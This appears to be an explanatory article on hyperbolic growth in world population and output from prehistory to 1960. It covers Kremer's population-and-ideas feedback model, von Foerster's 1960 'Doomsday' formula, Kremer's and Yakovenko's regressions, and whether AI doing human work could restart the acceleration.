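# Hyperbolic economic growth before 1960 and whether AI could restore it

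## What hyperbolic growth means

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so steeply that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Estimates of the world's population and economic output over the last 12,000 years roughly follow such a curve until the middle of the 20th century, when the growth rate stopped rising. Economists and forecasters disagree about what drove the acceleration and whether artificial intelligence (AI) that does human work could bring it back.

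### Population, output and output per person

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services produced in the world in a year, adjusted for inflation. It equals population multiplied by average output per person, which is also average income. Tom Davidson points out in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) that the world can therefore double its GWP by doubling either population or average income.

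The contributions of population and output per person to growth in gross world product (GWP) have changed over time. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, compiled a series for all three in 1990 dollars. He estimates that there were 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, each living on an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year, for a GWP of $1.6 billion. In 2019 the series has 7.6 billion people producing an average of $9,663 each, for a GWP of $73.6 trillion, about 46,000 times the starting figure. Almost all of the growth up to 1700 came from population, which grew 150-fold while output per person rose from $400 to $658. Between 1700 and 2019 the two contributed about equally, with population growing 13-fold and output per person 15-fold.

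It matters which of the three a claim is about. The 1960 paper that first fitted a hyperbolic curve to history dealt with population alone. Claims that the world economy sped up for ten thousand years are about GWP, as are most forecasts of a new acceleration. The best evidence for steady growth concerns output per person in frontier economies, the countries at the leading edge of technology, which cannot grow by copying others. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) shows that output per person in the United States, which usually stands for the frontier, has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years. GWP growth can rise while frontier incomes grow steadily, as happened between 1900 and 1960 because poorer countries had begun to catch up.

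### The equation

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time. Something that grows 1% a year doubles in about 70 years whether it starts at a thousand or a billion. Because the rate doesn't depend on size, two separate populations that each grow 1% a year would still grow 1% a year if they combined and began to interact.

Super-exponential growth is any growth whose percentage rate itself rises over time. Hyperbolic growth is the kind in which the rate rises as a power of the level:

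dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the level of population or output, t is time and s is a constant that sets the overall pace. B is the scale exponent, which measures how strongly size affects the growth rate. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s·y^B. If B is 0, the rate is s and growth is exponential. If B is 1, a world twice as large grows at twice the rate. If B is 0.55, a world twice as large grows 46% faster, since 2^0.55 is about 1.46.

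The equation is easy to solve with a change of variable. Let x = y^(−B), a quantity that shrinks as y grows. Its rate of change works out as −s·B, a constant, so x falls in a straight line and must hit zero on some definite date. Turning x back into y gives the solution, with y₀ as the starting level:

y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

y becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = y₀^(−B)/(s·B), which equals 1/(B × the starting growth rate). When B is 1, the graph is an ordinary hyperbola, hence the name. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports that each doubling of the world economy has multiplied the absolute amount of growth by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, which corresponds to a B of 0.5 to 0.75. In AI Impacts' example, an economy with a B of 0.5 that is growing at just 1% a year is 200 years from infinity.

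### Two worked examples

In this solution, the time y takes to double is (1 − 2^(−B))·y^(−B)/(s·B). The next doubling starts from 2y, and replacing y with 2y multiplies this expression by 2^(−B). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes 1,000 years. With B = 1, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before: 500 years, 250, 125 and so on. The lengths of these infinitely many doublings add up to 2,000 years. With B = 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate for GWP, each doubling takes about 0.68 times as long as the one before. The doublings take 1,000 years, 683, 467, 319 and so on, and the total is about 3,150 years. In general, the total is the length of the first doubling divided by 1 − 2^(−B).

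| | Exponential (B = 0) | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| Second doubling | 1,000 years | 683 years | 500 years |
| Fifth doubling | 1,000 years | 218 years | 63 years |
| Tenth doubling | 1,000 years | 32 years | 2 years |
| Time to grow 1,024-fold | 10,000 years | 3,085 years | 1,998 years |
| Time to infinity | never | about 3,150 years | 2,000 years |

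Someone with only rough figures would have trouble telling the three paths apart during the first two doublings. Almost all of the dramatic growth on a hyperbolic path comes in the last few percent of the time before it goes to infinity. The B = 1 curve gets there after 2,000 years, when the B = 0.55 curve has grown only about sixfold and the exponential one fourfold.

The value of B also depends on what one measures. Roodman gets 0.56 for population, nearly the same as for GWP, as expected given that output mostly tracked population for so long. He gets 1.70 for GWP per person, but that figure is less reliable, because income per person barely changed for millennia and then rose sharply within a few centuries, and a single smooth curve fits such a series badly.

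### What the infinity means

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must stop describing the world by the date at which its curve goes to infinity, and it may fail long before. That date is not a forecast of an event. Exponential growth cannot last forever either, but it never reaches infinity at a finite date. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) quotes the growth theorist Robert Solow's joke that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any bound eventually and quite another for it to do so "before Christmas."

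The equation would fail for different reasons depending on the quantity. For human population, the first limit is biological. AI Impacts notes that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in how many children people have. For output, Roodman suggests several possible reasons. One is that the equation treats innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps that reach the whole world instantly, when real inventions take years to adopt. Allowing for those delays removes the infinity, though output could still become enormous. Another is the limited flow of energy from the sun and the earth's interior. When he added natural resources to a simulated economy and let production use them up, the takeoff turned into a collapse. A hyperbolic fit to the past is thus weak evidence about where growth ends up, but it does suggest that growth will tend to speed up for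 as long as the conditions behind the fit persist.

An economy cannot reach infinite output, so forecasters need a threshold that it could cross. They usually use Davidson's definition of explosive growth, which is GWP growth above 30% a year. At that rate, GWP doubles every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. Davidson illustrates the pace with the electrification of factories and homes in Britain and the United States, which lasted from about 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

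Explosive growth and hyperbolic growth are different. An economy that grew at exactly 30% every year would be growing explosively, but its growth would be exponential. The world economy of 1800 was growing by less than 1% a year, but its growth rate was rising. Hyperbolic growth eventually becomes explosive because its growth rate rises without limit. Whatever the value of B, each tenfold rise in the growth rate takes a tenth as long as the one before. History roughly fits this pattern: by Davidson's account, GWP growth took thousands of years to go from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and a few hundred to go from 0.3% to 3%. If the pattern continued, going from 3% to 30% would take a few decades.

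### The record in brief

Roodman's figures, which are rough guesses for the early periods, imply that GWP grew by about 0.001% a year between 25,000 and 10,000 BCE, before farming. Once farming had spread, it grew by about 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1 CE, and by 0.1% over the next 1,700 years, though more slowly in the first millennium. Growth then rose to 0.5% a year from 1700 to 1820, 2.1% from 1870 to 1913, and almost 5% from 1950 to 1970, before falling to an average of 3.5% from 1970 to 2019. Paul Christiano's blog post *Hyperbolic growth* shows a similar pattern in doubling times, using estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong. Counting from the year 0, world output took 1,000 years to double, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The doubling that ended in 1995 took 20 years, and the one after it was taking even longer.

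That sequence is less regular than either worked example. Its doubling times also shrink faster than those of the B = 0.55 curve, as each doubling up to 1975 took on average a little over half as long as the last. Estimates of B therefore depend on the period and the data. "Around 1960" is also approximate. Population growth peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year according to Roodman, and output growth peaked at about the same time.

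### Two questions

This growth may have been a single continuous process, in which the same feedback from size to growth operated in 5000 BCE and in 1900, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions were fluctuations around one long curve. Or growth may have jumped from one fairly steady rate to another, with a large jump around the Industrial Revolution. In that case, a hyperbola drawn through the data would connect events that had different causes. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel leans toward the second view. He finds that the hyperbolic model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth when he estimates a key parameter from more recent data, and he concludes that history gives less reason to expect a future growth explosion than it might seem to.

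Whether AI can restart the acceleration depends partly on what caused it. AI Impacts leaves open whether growth sped up because the economy was getting larger or because there were more people. If population was the cause, for instance because more people have more ideas, then falling birth rates would explain why the acceleration stopped. Machines that do people's work, including research, might then supply the growing workforce that births no longer provide.

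Knowing whether growth was hyperbolic before 1960 does not settle whether AI could make it hyperbolic again. Even if a single feedback loop drove growth throughout history, AI would have to take over enough of the work to restore that loop. Davidson argues that if growth instead came in jumps, anyone who rules out explosive growth for that reason still has to explain why there will be no more jumps.

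## The theory of how people, ideas and output speed one another up

The usual explanation for hyperbolic growth is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people. In 1988, the demographer Ronald Lee put both halves of the loop into one mathematical model. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer changed the form of Lee's equations and arrived at the hyperbolic equation, with a scale exponent (B) of 1.

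The link from technology to population comes from Thomas Malthus. In a Malthusian economy, the amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. An invention that raises income lets the population grow until there is so little land per person that income falls back to near subsistence.

### More people, more inventors

The idea that larger populations produce more new technology dates back at least to 1682, when William Petty argued that an ingenious person is more likely to turn up among 4 million people than among 400 (cited in Simon 1980, *The Technological Progress Function and Labor Force Size*). Kuznets (1960), in *Population Change and Aggregate Output*, made the argument more precise by assuming that 0.05% of any population are geniuses and that larger fractions are talented or well above average. A population twice the size then has twice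 as many of each, provided that the additional people get as much education and equipment as everyone else.

Kuznets thought that twice as many inventors would make more than twice as many discoveries. Progress in chemistry helps physics, and both help biology, so a larger group that covers more fields makes more discoveries per person. He also thought that creative people do better when surrounded by many others, which is why so much intellectual progress has happened in large cities. He called the argument "venturesome" and offered it as a hypothesis.

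In Simon's model of individual inventors, duplicated work matters less as the population grows. Simon built the model to examine the objection that additional inventors would mostly repeat each other's work. Each new idea can combine with every existing one, so the number of possible inventions rises faster than the number of people looking for them. Eventually the only limit on invention is how many ideas one person can produce.

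The demographer Ansley Coale rejected the approach in a 1971 letter that Simon quotes. Classical Athens had a few thousand educated people, and Renaissance Florence was no larger than Trenton, New Jersey, yet Coale thought that Florence had arguably done more for modern civilization in a few centuries than the United States. His examples show that inventiveness per person varies enormously, which is compatible with the theory. Kremer grants that institutions may explain most of the differences between societies and most of the changes over short periods. He needs to assume only that these differences are unrelated to population, in which case more people still means more invention over the long run.

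Boserup (1965), in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth*, argued instead that population growth pushes farming communities to improve their own methods. As land becomes scarce, farmers work longer hours, leave fields fallow for less time and adopt better tools. *Provisioning an Early City*, a study of farming around Angkor in Cambodia, cites research on African smallholders that partly supports her. Farmers in denser areas use more fertilizer, but their farms are smaller and earn less. Kremer objects that if need drives invention, rising incomes should have weakened the effort to invent, but incomes and the pace of invention rose together. The argument that more people means more inventors avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require anyone to be short of food.

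### Why ideas have to be nonrival

The loop depends on the total number of ideas rather than the number per person, which makes sense only because ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once without using it up. The code for the first spreadsheet, for example, made any number of workers more productive, whereas one more computer helps only one worker. In *Paul Romer*, Jones (2019) reviews the work on nonrivalry that won Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics.

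Romer's argument starts with a factory that makes computers. To double its output, the owner can build an identical factory with equally skilled workers, without having to invent the computer again. Doubling the rival inputs (buildings, machines, workers and materials) therefore doubles output with the existing stock of ideas. If the stock of ideas doubles too, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

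A larger population has an advantage only because ideas are nonrival. If each idea could serve only one user, twice as many people would have twice as many ideas, but each person would be no more productive. Nonrivalry also means that when two separate populations merge, each can use the other's inventions, which raises their combined growth rate.

### The model, step by step

Kremer starts with an equation for output:

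Y = A·p^α

Y is output, A is the level of technology and p is population. Land is fixed, so he sets it to 1 and it drops out of the equation. The exponent α is between 0 and 1 and measures how much output rises as population grows. If α is 2/3, then 10% more people produce about 6.6% more, and income per person falls by 3%.

Income per person is output divided by population, or A·p^(α−1). In a Malthusian economy it always returns to a subsistence level, which can be written m. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the number of people that a given technology can support:

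p = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

With α at 2/3, the exponent 1/(1−α) is 3, so doubling the level of technology makes room for eight times as many people at the same standard of living. For small changes, each 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. In general:

growth rate of p = (growth rate of A)/(1−α)

The next assumption concerns invention. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and an invention raises technology by a given percentage. If g is research productivity per person, then:

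growth rate of A = g·p

Substituting this into the previous equation gives the result:

growth rate of p = g·p/(1−α)

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to 1. Total output grows at the same rate because it is population multiplied by a constant subsistence income.

The same Malthusian economy would grow exponentially if technology improved at a steady rate regardless of population. If technology never improved, population would level off, as animal populations do when food is limited. Growth is hyperbolic only when a larger population speeds up technological progress and better technology in turn supports a larger population.

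The population in these equations is everyone who shares a pool of ideas, which is rarely the population of one country. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was far richer because it had the skills and institutions to use inventions made elsewhere. The model predicts that the larger of two societies will advance faster only if they have no contact.

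The model also assumes that population adjusts instantly to new technology. Kremer drops this assumption in a fuller version, where the level of income limits how fast population can grow. As technology improves faster, population falls behind and income per person rises. If people have fewer children once they are rich enough, population growth then slows, and the acceleration can end.

### Lee's version without an infinity

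Lee's 1988 model contains the same two links, but its growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology, so doubling either one adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. Roodman points out that the solutions are double exponentials, which can grow ever faster but never reach infinity at a finite date.

A one-variable simplification shows how similar the two kinds of curve can look. Suppose the first doubling takes 1,000 years, and the growth rate doubles in that time and then rises by the same amount with every later doubling. The next three doublings take 585, 415 and 322 years, compared with 683, 467 and 319 on the earlier hyperbolic curve with a B of 0.55. The curves separate later, with the tenth doubling taking 138 years on the first curve and 32 on the hyperbolic one. The first curve also never reaches infinity, because its doubling times have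 no finite sum. The theory of the loop therefore supports acceleration more firmly than it supports reaching infinity by a finite date, which depends on the exact form of the equations.

### When ideas get harder to find

The simple model assumes that a given number of people always raises technology by the same percentage. That may be too optimistic, since the easiest discoveries may come first. A more general research equation allows for this:

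growth rate of A = constant × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research input, such as the number of people looking for ideas. The exponent λ measures the gain from more input. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Duplicated work would push λ below 1, and the benefits that Kuznets saw in larger groups would push it above 1. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they don't get harder to find. If β is 1, each researcher adds the same absolute amount to technology however advanced it already is, so the percentage gain shrinks. The ratio λ/β, called r or the returns to research, is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

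With a constant number of researchers, any β above 0 makes technological growth slow down. In a Malthusian economy the number is not constant, because better technology supports more people and therefore more researchers. Kremer works out the combined effect. Population p takes the place of S, and the Malthusian condition gives A = m·p^(1−α). Substituting both into the research equation yields:

growth rate of p = constant × p^(λ − β(1−α))

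B is now λ − β(1−α). In Kremer's example, λ and β are both 1, which makes B equal to α, or about 2/3. Each invention adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, but growth is still hyperbolic. A world with twice as many people grows about 59% faster instead of 100% faster.

Growth can accelerate even as research gets harder, because an improvement in technology raises the number of researchers more than proportionally. With α at 2/3, technology that is 1% better supports 3% more people, who do 3% more research if λ is 1. The next 1% improvement is about β% harder to find, so growth speeds up as long as β is less than 3. For other values of λ and α, growth speeds up if r exceeds 1−α, the share of output that goes to land.

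Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, reaches an equivalent condition in a model where people choose how many children to have. He describes it as a race between technical progress and the diminishing returns from a fixed supply of land. The smaller land's share of output, the more easily technical progress can outpace those diminishing returns. Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate of this share for poor farming economies, since landlords usually took less than half of a sharecropper's harvest and not all work was farming. When he adds machines and other capital to the model, he uses 0.1 for illustration, which raises B in his example from 2/3 to 0.9.

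| Case | λ | β | Land's share | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas get no harder to find | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Each invention adds a fixed amount | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| The same, with capital included | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Kremer's fit to old and recent growth | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Roodman's β for the United States | 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| The same β with more land | 1 | 4 | 1/3 | −0.33 |

Population history alone cannot separate λ from β, because only their combination affects B. It cannot even show that population affects technology. If λ were 0 and β were −3, technology would speed up its own growth with no help from population, and the ancient record would look the same. Kremer rules this out with modern data. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War. With those values, its growth rate would have risen eightfold. But the growth of income per person rose from 0.5% to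 2% a year during the 19th century and did not rise by another 1.5 percentage points in the 20th. He concludes that β cannot be negative. Since he found population growth to be roughly proportional to population, λ must then be about 1 or more.

To estimate λ and β, Kremer also assumes that frontier economies are now growing steadily, with technology improving by 2% a year and population growing by 1%. This gives a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6, but the estimates are only as reliable as the assumption of steady growth. Roodman gets a β of 4.0 from American data for 1930 to 2015, using research spending instead of the number of researchers. If β had been that high in ancient farming, and λ had been 1, growth would have accelerated only if land's share was below a quarter. There is little reason to expect β to be the same for Neolithic farmers and modern laboratories, but the contrast shows that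 the argument fails for some plausible values.

### Why steady growth is a special case

The Malthusian model has two inputs that build up over time, people and technology, while Roodman's has four: technology, capital, population and human capital (skills and education). These inputs are accumulable, meaning that spending output on them can increase their stock. Roodman holds a fifth input, natural resources, fixed. Every year, the economy reinvests part of its output in each accumulable input, while some of the existing stock wears out, dies or disappears. Davidson likewise treats labour, capital and technology as having been accumulable over the last 10,000 years.

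In this model, growth can stay at a constant positive rate only if the parameters take special values. Otherwise, it typically either speeds up without limit or gives way to decline.

In Roodman's illustration, fixed resources have a 10% share in production, and capital, population and human capital have 30% each. Suppose that output and those three inputs all grow at some rate x. The three inputs account for 0.9x of the growth in output, so better technology must supply the remaining 0.1x. Research spending is a constant share of output, so it also grows at x, while ideas get harder to find at a rate of β × 0.1x. Technology can keep growing steadily only if these two rates are equal, which requires β to be exactly 10.

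Growth accelerates if β is below 10, because research spending then grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, and slows down if β is above 10. Roodman expresses the same threshold with a parameter φ, equal to 1−β, which must be above −9 for growth to accelerate. A β of 10 would be extreme, because every doubling of technology would make the next 1% improvement about 1,000 times as expensive. With Roodman's American estimate of 4.0, each doubling makes it 16 times as expensive. If no input were fixed, growth would accelerate for any value of β.

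Acceleration is not guaranteed even then, because an economy that starts out too small can shrink. Roodman ran two simulations in which population started at 1 and the other accumulable inputs started at a much lower level. When that level was 0.03117, the economy hardly changed for a very long time and then exploded around the year 1800. When it was 0.03107, about 0.3% lower, wear and decay outpaced reinvestment and the economy fell into a poverty trap. Roodman chose the numbers to make the takeoff fall at a familiar date, so the simulations are not evidence about real history. They show that a system with no outside push can stay almost still for millennia before taking off, and that a small difference in where it starts can determine whether it takes off at all.

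The multi-factor model also gives some support to fitting a single hyperbolic curve to population or gross world product. As one input approaches infinity, the others either do so at the same moment or dwindle away. The growth of each exploding input comes to resemble the one-variable equation, with the same scale exponent for all of them. The resemblance is close only near the takeoff and may be poor for the long period of slow growth before it.

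Robert Solow's textbook growth model settles into steady growth instead of accelerating because, as Roodman explains, it assumes that at least one input, such as technology or the workforce, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Growth in the rest of the economy then settles to a pace set by that input. If population stops responding to output, it becomes an outside input too. Long-run growth then depends on how fast research effort grows, which *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* describes as the essence of semi-endogenous growth theory. The loop can therefore produce either accelerating or steady growth, depending on which inputs respond to output.

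### What the theory leaves out

The theory's largest omission is institutions. In Jones's simulation of history, the number of new ideas per year rises 110,000-fold between 25,000 BCE and the 20th century. Population growth accounts for a factor of 108, and earlier discoveries making later ones easier accounts for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 comes from inventors receiving a larger share of output, through patents, prizes, patrons and more secure property rights in general. Without the 20th century's improvements in these institutions, the Industrial Revolution in his model would have come more than 300 years later.

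Jones varied that share to make his simulation match the population record exactly, so the factor of 245 may include the effects of other causes, such as schooling or the rise of experimental science. Even so, his result seriously qualifies the simple loop. Population growth is essential to his account, but on its own it explains only a small part of the increase in invention.

Income could also affect how much people invent. Kremer notes that research productivity was low in populous, poor countries such as India and China, which suggests that people invent more when they are better off. Population growth that makes everyone poorer might then reduce invention. With land's share at one-third, he calculates that this would happen only if a person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. In a Malthusian economy, the effect disappears over the long run because population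 grows when technology improves, which returns income to its earlier level. Over shorter periods, the effect could hide or even reverse the link between population and invention.

The simple equations leave out wars, famines and epidemics. Jones represents such events as temporary falls in productivity. In his model, something like an industrial revolution is inevitable for a range of parameter values, but its date is quite sensitive to shocks and to the choice of parameters.

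Technology can also disappear. Jones gives the example of concrete, which the Romans knew how to make and later builders had to reinvent. Roodman's illustration includes a 0.1% annual loss of technology, but the simple Malthusian model includes none. A society that is too small or too disrupted to pass on what it knows could lose technology, even if its members were as inventive as anyone else.

Finally, ideas take time to spread. The simple model assumes that everyone in the world can use an invention immediately, but for most of history oceans kept some populations entirely apart. The number of people who could learn from one another was therefore smaller than the world population. That number could jump when trade or migration connected two regions, which would speed up invention even if the population did not grow. Patents and secrecy also slow the spread of ideas, although patents reward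 the inventors whose work sustains the feedback loop.

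## World population from prehistory to 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to world population in *Doomsday*, almost three decades before Lee modeled the feedback between people and technology. They worked in an electrical engineering department and had no economic theory, but they had an argument about cooperation. In most species, they argued, a denser population grows more slowly because its members compete for food and space, and the numbers level off, as with fruit flies in a milk bottle. People, however, can talk to each other and form coalitions. A large enough coalition makes humanity in effect a single player in a game against nature, and a bigger coalition may play that game better.

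They therefore assumed that the growth rate is proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population and k is a constant. Their argument doesn't determine k, so it has to be estimated from the data. They offered only general signs of cooperation, such as the growth of cities and mass communication, so their case depends on how well the curve fits.

### The 1960 formula

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population for dates between the year 0 and 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copies of others. The best fit was:

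N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the date in years, and the exponent k is 0.99, with a margin of error of 0.009. The scale exponent B is 1/k, or 1.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population, as in Kremer's simple model. The formula's values typically differ from the 24 estimates by about 7%.

In 1900 there were 126.87 years left until the date in the formula. Raising that to the power of 0.99 gives 120.9, and dividing 179 billion by 120.9 gives 1.48 billion people. The series that Kremer later used has 1.63 billion. For 1960 the formula gives 2.79 billion, against a count of 3.02 billion. The same series, which Jones also used, allows a comparison over a longer period:

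| Year | Formula (millions) | Kremer's series (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 28 | 5 |
| 1 CE | 95 | 170 |
| 1000 | 187 | 265 |
| 1500 | 362 | 425 |
| 1800 | 833 | 900 |
| 1900 | 1,481 | 1,625 |
| 1960 | 2,792 | 3,019 |
| 1990 | 5,033 | 5,333 |

From 1800 on, the formula is within 10% of these figures. It is much less accurate for antiquity, giving little more than half of Kremer's number for the year 1, so the 7% error depends partly on the choice of ancient estimates. The formula also fails outside the period it was meant for. Between 5000 BCE and the year 1, population grew 34-fold in Kremer's series, but the formula gives only 3.4-fold growth.

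Von Foerster and colleagues had a better argument for the formula than its fit to the data. They calculated that Charlemagne, using only the evidence he could have had, would have predicted the date when population would become infinite to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Nobody at Charlemagne's court was estimating world population, so the exercise tests whether the early part of the series gives roughly the same date as the whole. They report that it does, but don't show the calculation.

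### Friday, 13 November 2026

The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, but its margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the exact day, 13 November, had no statistical meaning. The physicist Victor Yakovenko writes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) that the day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

It is less clear how much of the rest was a joke. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician, defended the article in earnest against critical letters and never wrote about human population again. The article did make a practical proposal to cut the average family to just over two children. Demographers disliked the article. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes Harold Dorn's 1962 verdict that the forecast would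 set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability."

Dorn was wrong about that. The formula predicted world population better than most demographers did throughout the 1970s and 1980s, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), and population fell behind it only around 1993. Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 note on the subject *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*.

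This success is partly luck, because population was already 8% above the curve in 1960. The growth rate fell behind the formula much earlier than the level did. During the 1980s the formula required growth of 2.4% a year, but population grew by only 1.8%, and this slower growth did not erase the lead until the 1990s. Checking only the size of the population would therefore have revealed the end of the acceleration a decade or two late.

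For 2023 the formula gives 47 billion people, nearly six times the actual number. On 13 November 2026 there were about 8.33 billion, a figure extrapolated from the UN-based projections in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) of 8.30 billion people on 1 July 2026 and growth of 0.83% a year.

### Kremer's regressions

Kremer tested the relationship between population and growth directly by dividing the time from one million BCE to 1990 into 37 intervals and comparing the population at the start of each with the average growth rate during it. Edward Deevey's estimates cover the time before 10,000 BCE, and Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* covers most of the rest, with United Nations figures for the 20th century. Kremer's simple model predicts a straight line through zero on a graph of growth rate against population.

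He found such a line. A billion more people went with 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, and the growth rate at zero population was indistinguishable from zero. Population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. He then repeated the regression for shorter periods, other authors' estimates and single regions:

| Data | Intervals | Extra annual growth per billion people (percentage points) | Standard error |
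|---|---|---|---|
| Full series | 37 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| After 200 BCE | 27 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Full series, long intervals weighted more | 37 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| After 200 BCE, long intervals weighted more | 27 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Even intervals of about 200 years | 11 | 1.11 | 0.16 |
| Durand's estimates | 5 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Deevey's estimates | 10 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Clark's estimates | 18 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
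| Europe, 200 BCE to 1975 | 22 | 1.55 | 0.32 |
| China, 200 BCE to 1975 | 22 | 1.21 | 0.41 |
| India, 200 BCE to 1975 | 22 | 4.08 | 0.48 |

The figure for 200-year intervals is higher because the regression compares the average growth rate over each interval with the smaller population at the start. Over two centuries, population grows a great deal, and the growth rate rises with it.

Regional figures should also be higher than the world figure of 0.52. Europe, China and India each held roughly a sixth to a quarter of the world's people, so if they all drew on the same ideas, each region's figure would be between 2 and 3. India's is well above that range, and Europe's and China's are below it. In China, population accounted for only 30% of the variation in growth. The direction of the effect is much more consistent across the regions than its size.

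Kremer also estimated the exponent, B, from the data instead of assuming that it was 1. When he gave long intervals more weight, he got 1.03 from all the data and 1.22 after leaving out the intervals that start in 1970 and 1980, when growth was no longer rising. Without the extra weight, the corresponding estimates were 1.43 and 0.91. Leaving out a slowdown should raise the estimate, but here it falls, so Kremer's table may have those two figures the wrong way round. All four estimates are compatible with hyperbolic growth, though Kremer warns that a wide range of exponents fits almost equally well.

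The ancient estimates may be unreliable, but random errors would work against Kremer's result. If an estimate for some year is too low, growth after that year looks too fast, which makes small populations appear to grow quickly. A bias shared by the people who made the estimates would be more serious, but Kremer points out that McEvedy and Jones expected a different pattern, in which population jumped after a great invention such as farming and then levelled off.

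A harder problem is that the early intervals barely affect the result. In Kremer's series, 7 million people lived in 4000 BCE, and the population grew by 0.07% a year over the next millennium. The regression line predicts 0.004%, which is too low by a factor of almost 20. But the error is less than a tenth of a percentage point, tiny next to 20th-century growth of 2%, so it barely worsens the fit. A straight line that passes close to the modern points will also pass close to the ancient ones, because all the ancient growth rates are near zero.

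Kremer answers the objection that the pattern is only modern by averaging growth over very long periods. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% from then to the year 1, and by 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. Growth was therefore accelerating long before the Industrial Revolution. But between the last two periods, the growth rate only doubled while the typical population rose about 12-fold. If the growth rate were proportional to population, it would also have risen about 12-fold.

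He also stopped the regression at successively later dates to see when the relationship would have become statistically significant. Without extra weight for long intervals, it is significant by 4000 BCE but loses significance as the Roman empire declines. It becomes significant again around 1000 CE, loses significance with the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and regains it by 1500. The only interruption after that is in the 17th century, when war devastated Germany and the Ming dynasty fell. With the extra weight, the relationship is significant at every date after 4000 BCE.

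Variables other than population could produce such a fit. Kremer found that the calendar year explains almost nothing, because it rises steadily while growth rises faster and faster. But an exponential function of the year, with the right constant, can make population statistically redundant. He answers that few economic quantities grew exponentially over this period, and that his explanation has a theory behind it. That is a fair reason to prefer population, but it comes from the theory rather than the regression.

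### A hyperbola only since 1700

Yakovenko used newer estimates, from 10,000 BCE to 2023, and an equation with room for both kinds of growth:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

Dividing by N gives the percentage growth rate, 1/T + N/C, where T and C are constants. Growth is nearly exponential while the population is small, because the first term dominates. As the population increases, the second term comes to dominate and growth becomes nearly hyperbolic, with a B of 1.

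No single pair of constants fitted the whole record. For the period up to 1700, he found a T of 2,800 years, which means growth of 0.036% a year plus 0.09 percentage points for every billion people. (The paper's abstract gives T as 2,080 years, evidently a misprint, since only 2,800 agrees with the other constants in the text.) Until about 3000 BCE there were so few people that the second term added little, and population grew almost exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then accelerated mildly. If the same curve had continued after 1700, there would be 0.8 billion people today.

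For 1700 to 2000, Yakovenko's equation has different constants, giving growth of 0.17% a year plus 0.38 percentage points per billion people. The effect of population on growth is four times as strong as in the earlier period and much closer to Kremer's 0.52. Both analyses model growth as a straight-line function of population, but Kremer uses one line through zero for the whole of history, while Yakovenko uses two lines that start above zero, which avoids the large proportional errors in the ancient period. Yakovenko's 0.036% is almost the same as Kremer's average growth rate for the ten millennia before the year 1.

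Kremer's tests give some support for a change around the Industrial Revolution. He found no sign of a break in 1800 when he used all his data, but he did find one when he ended the series in 1960. The slowdown after 1960 may have hidden an earlier increase in the effect of population on growth. Yakovenko judges his curves mainly by how well they appear to fit the data and does not test statistically whether two curves fit better than one.

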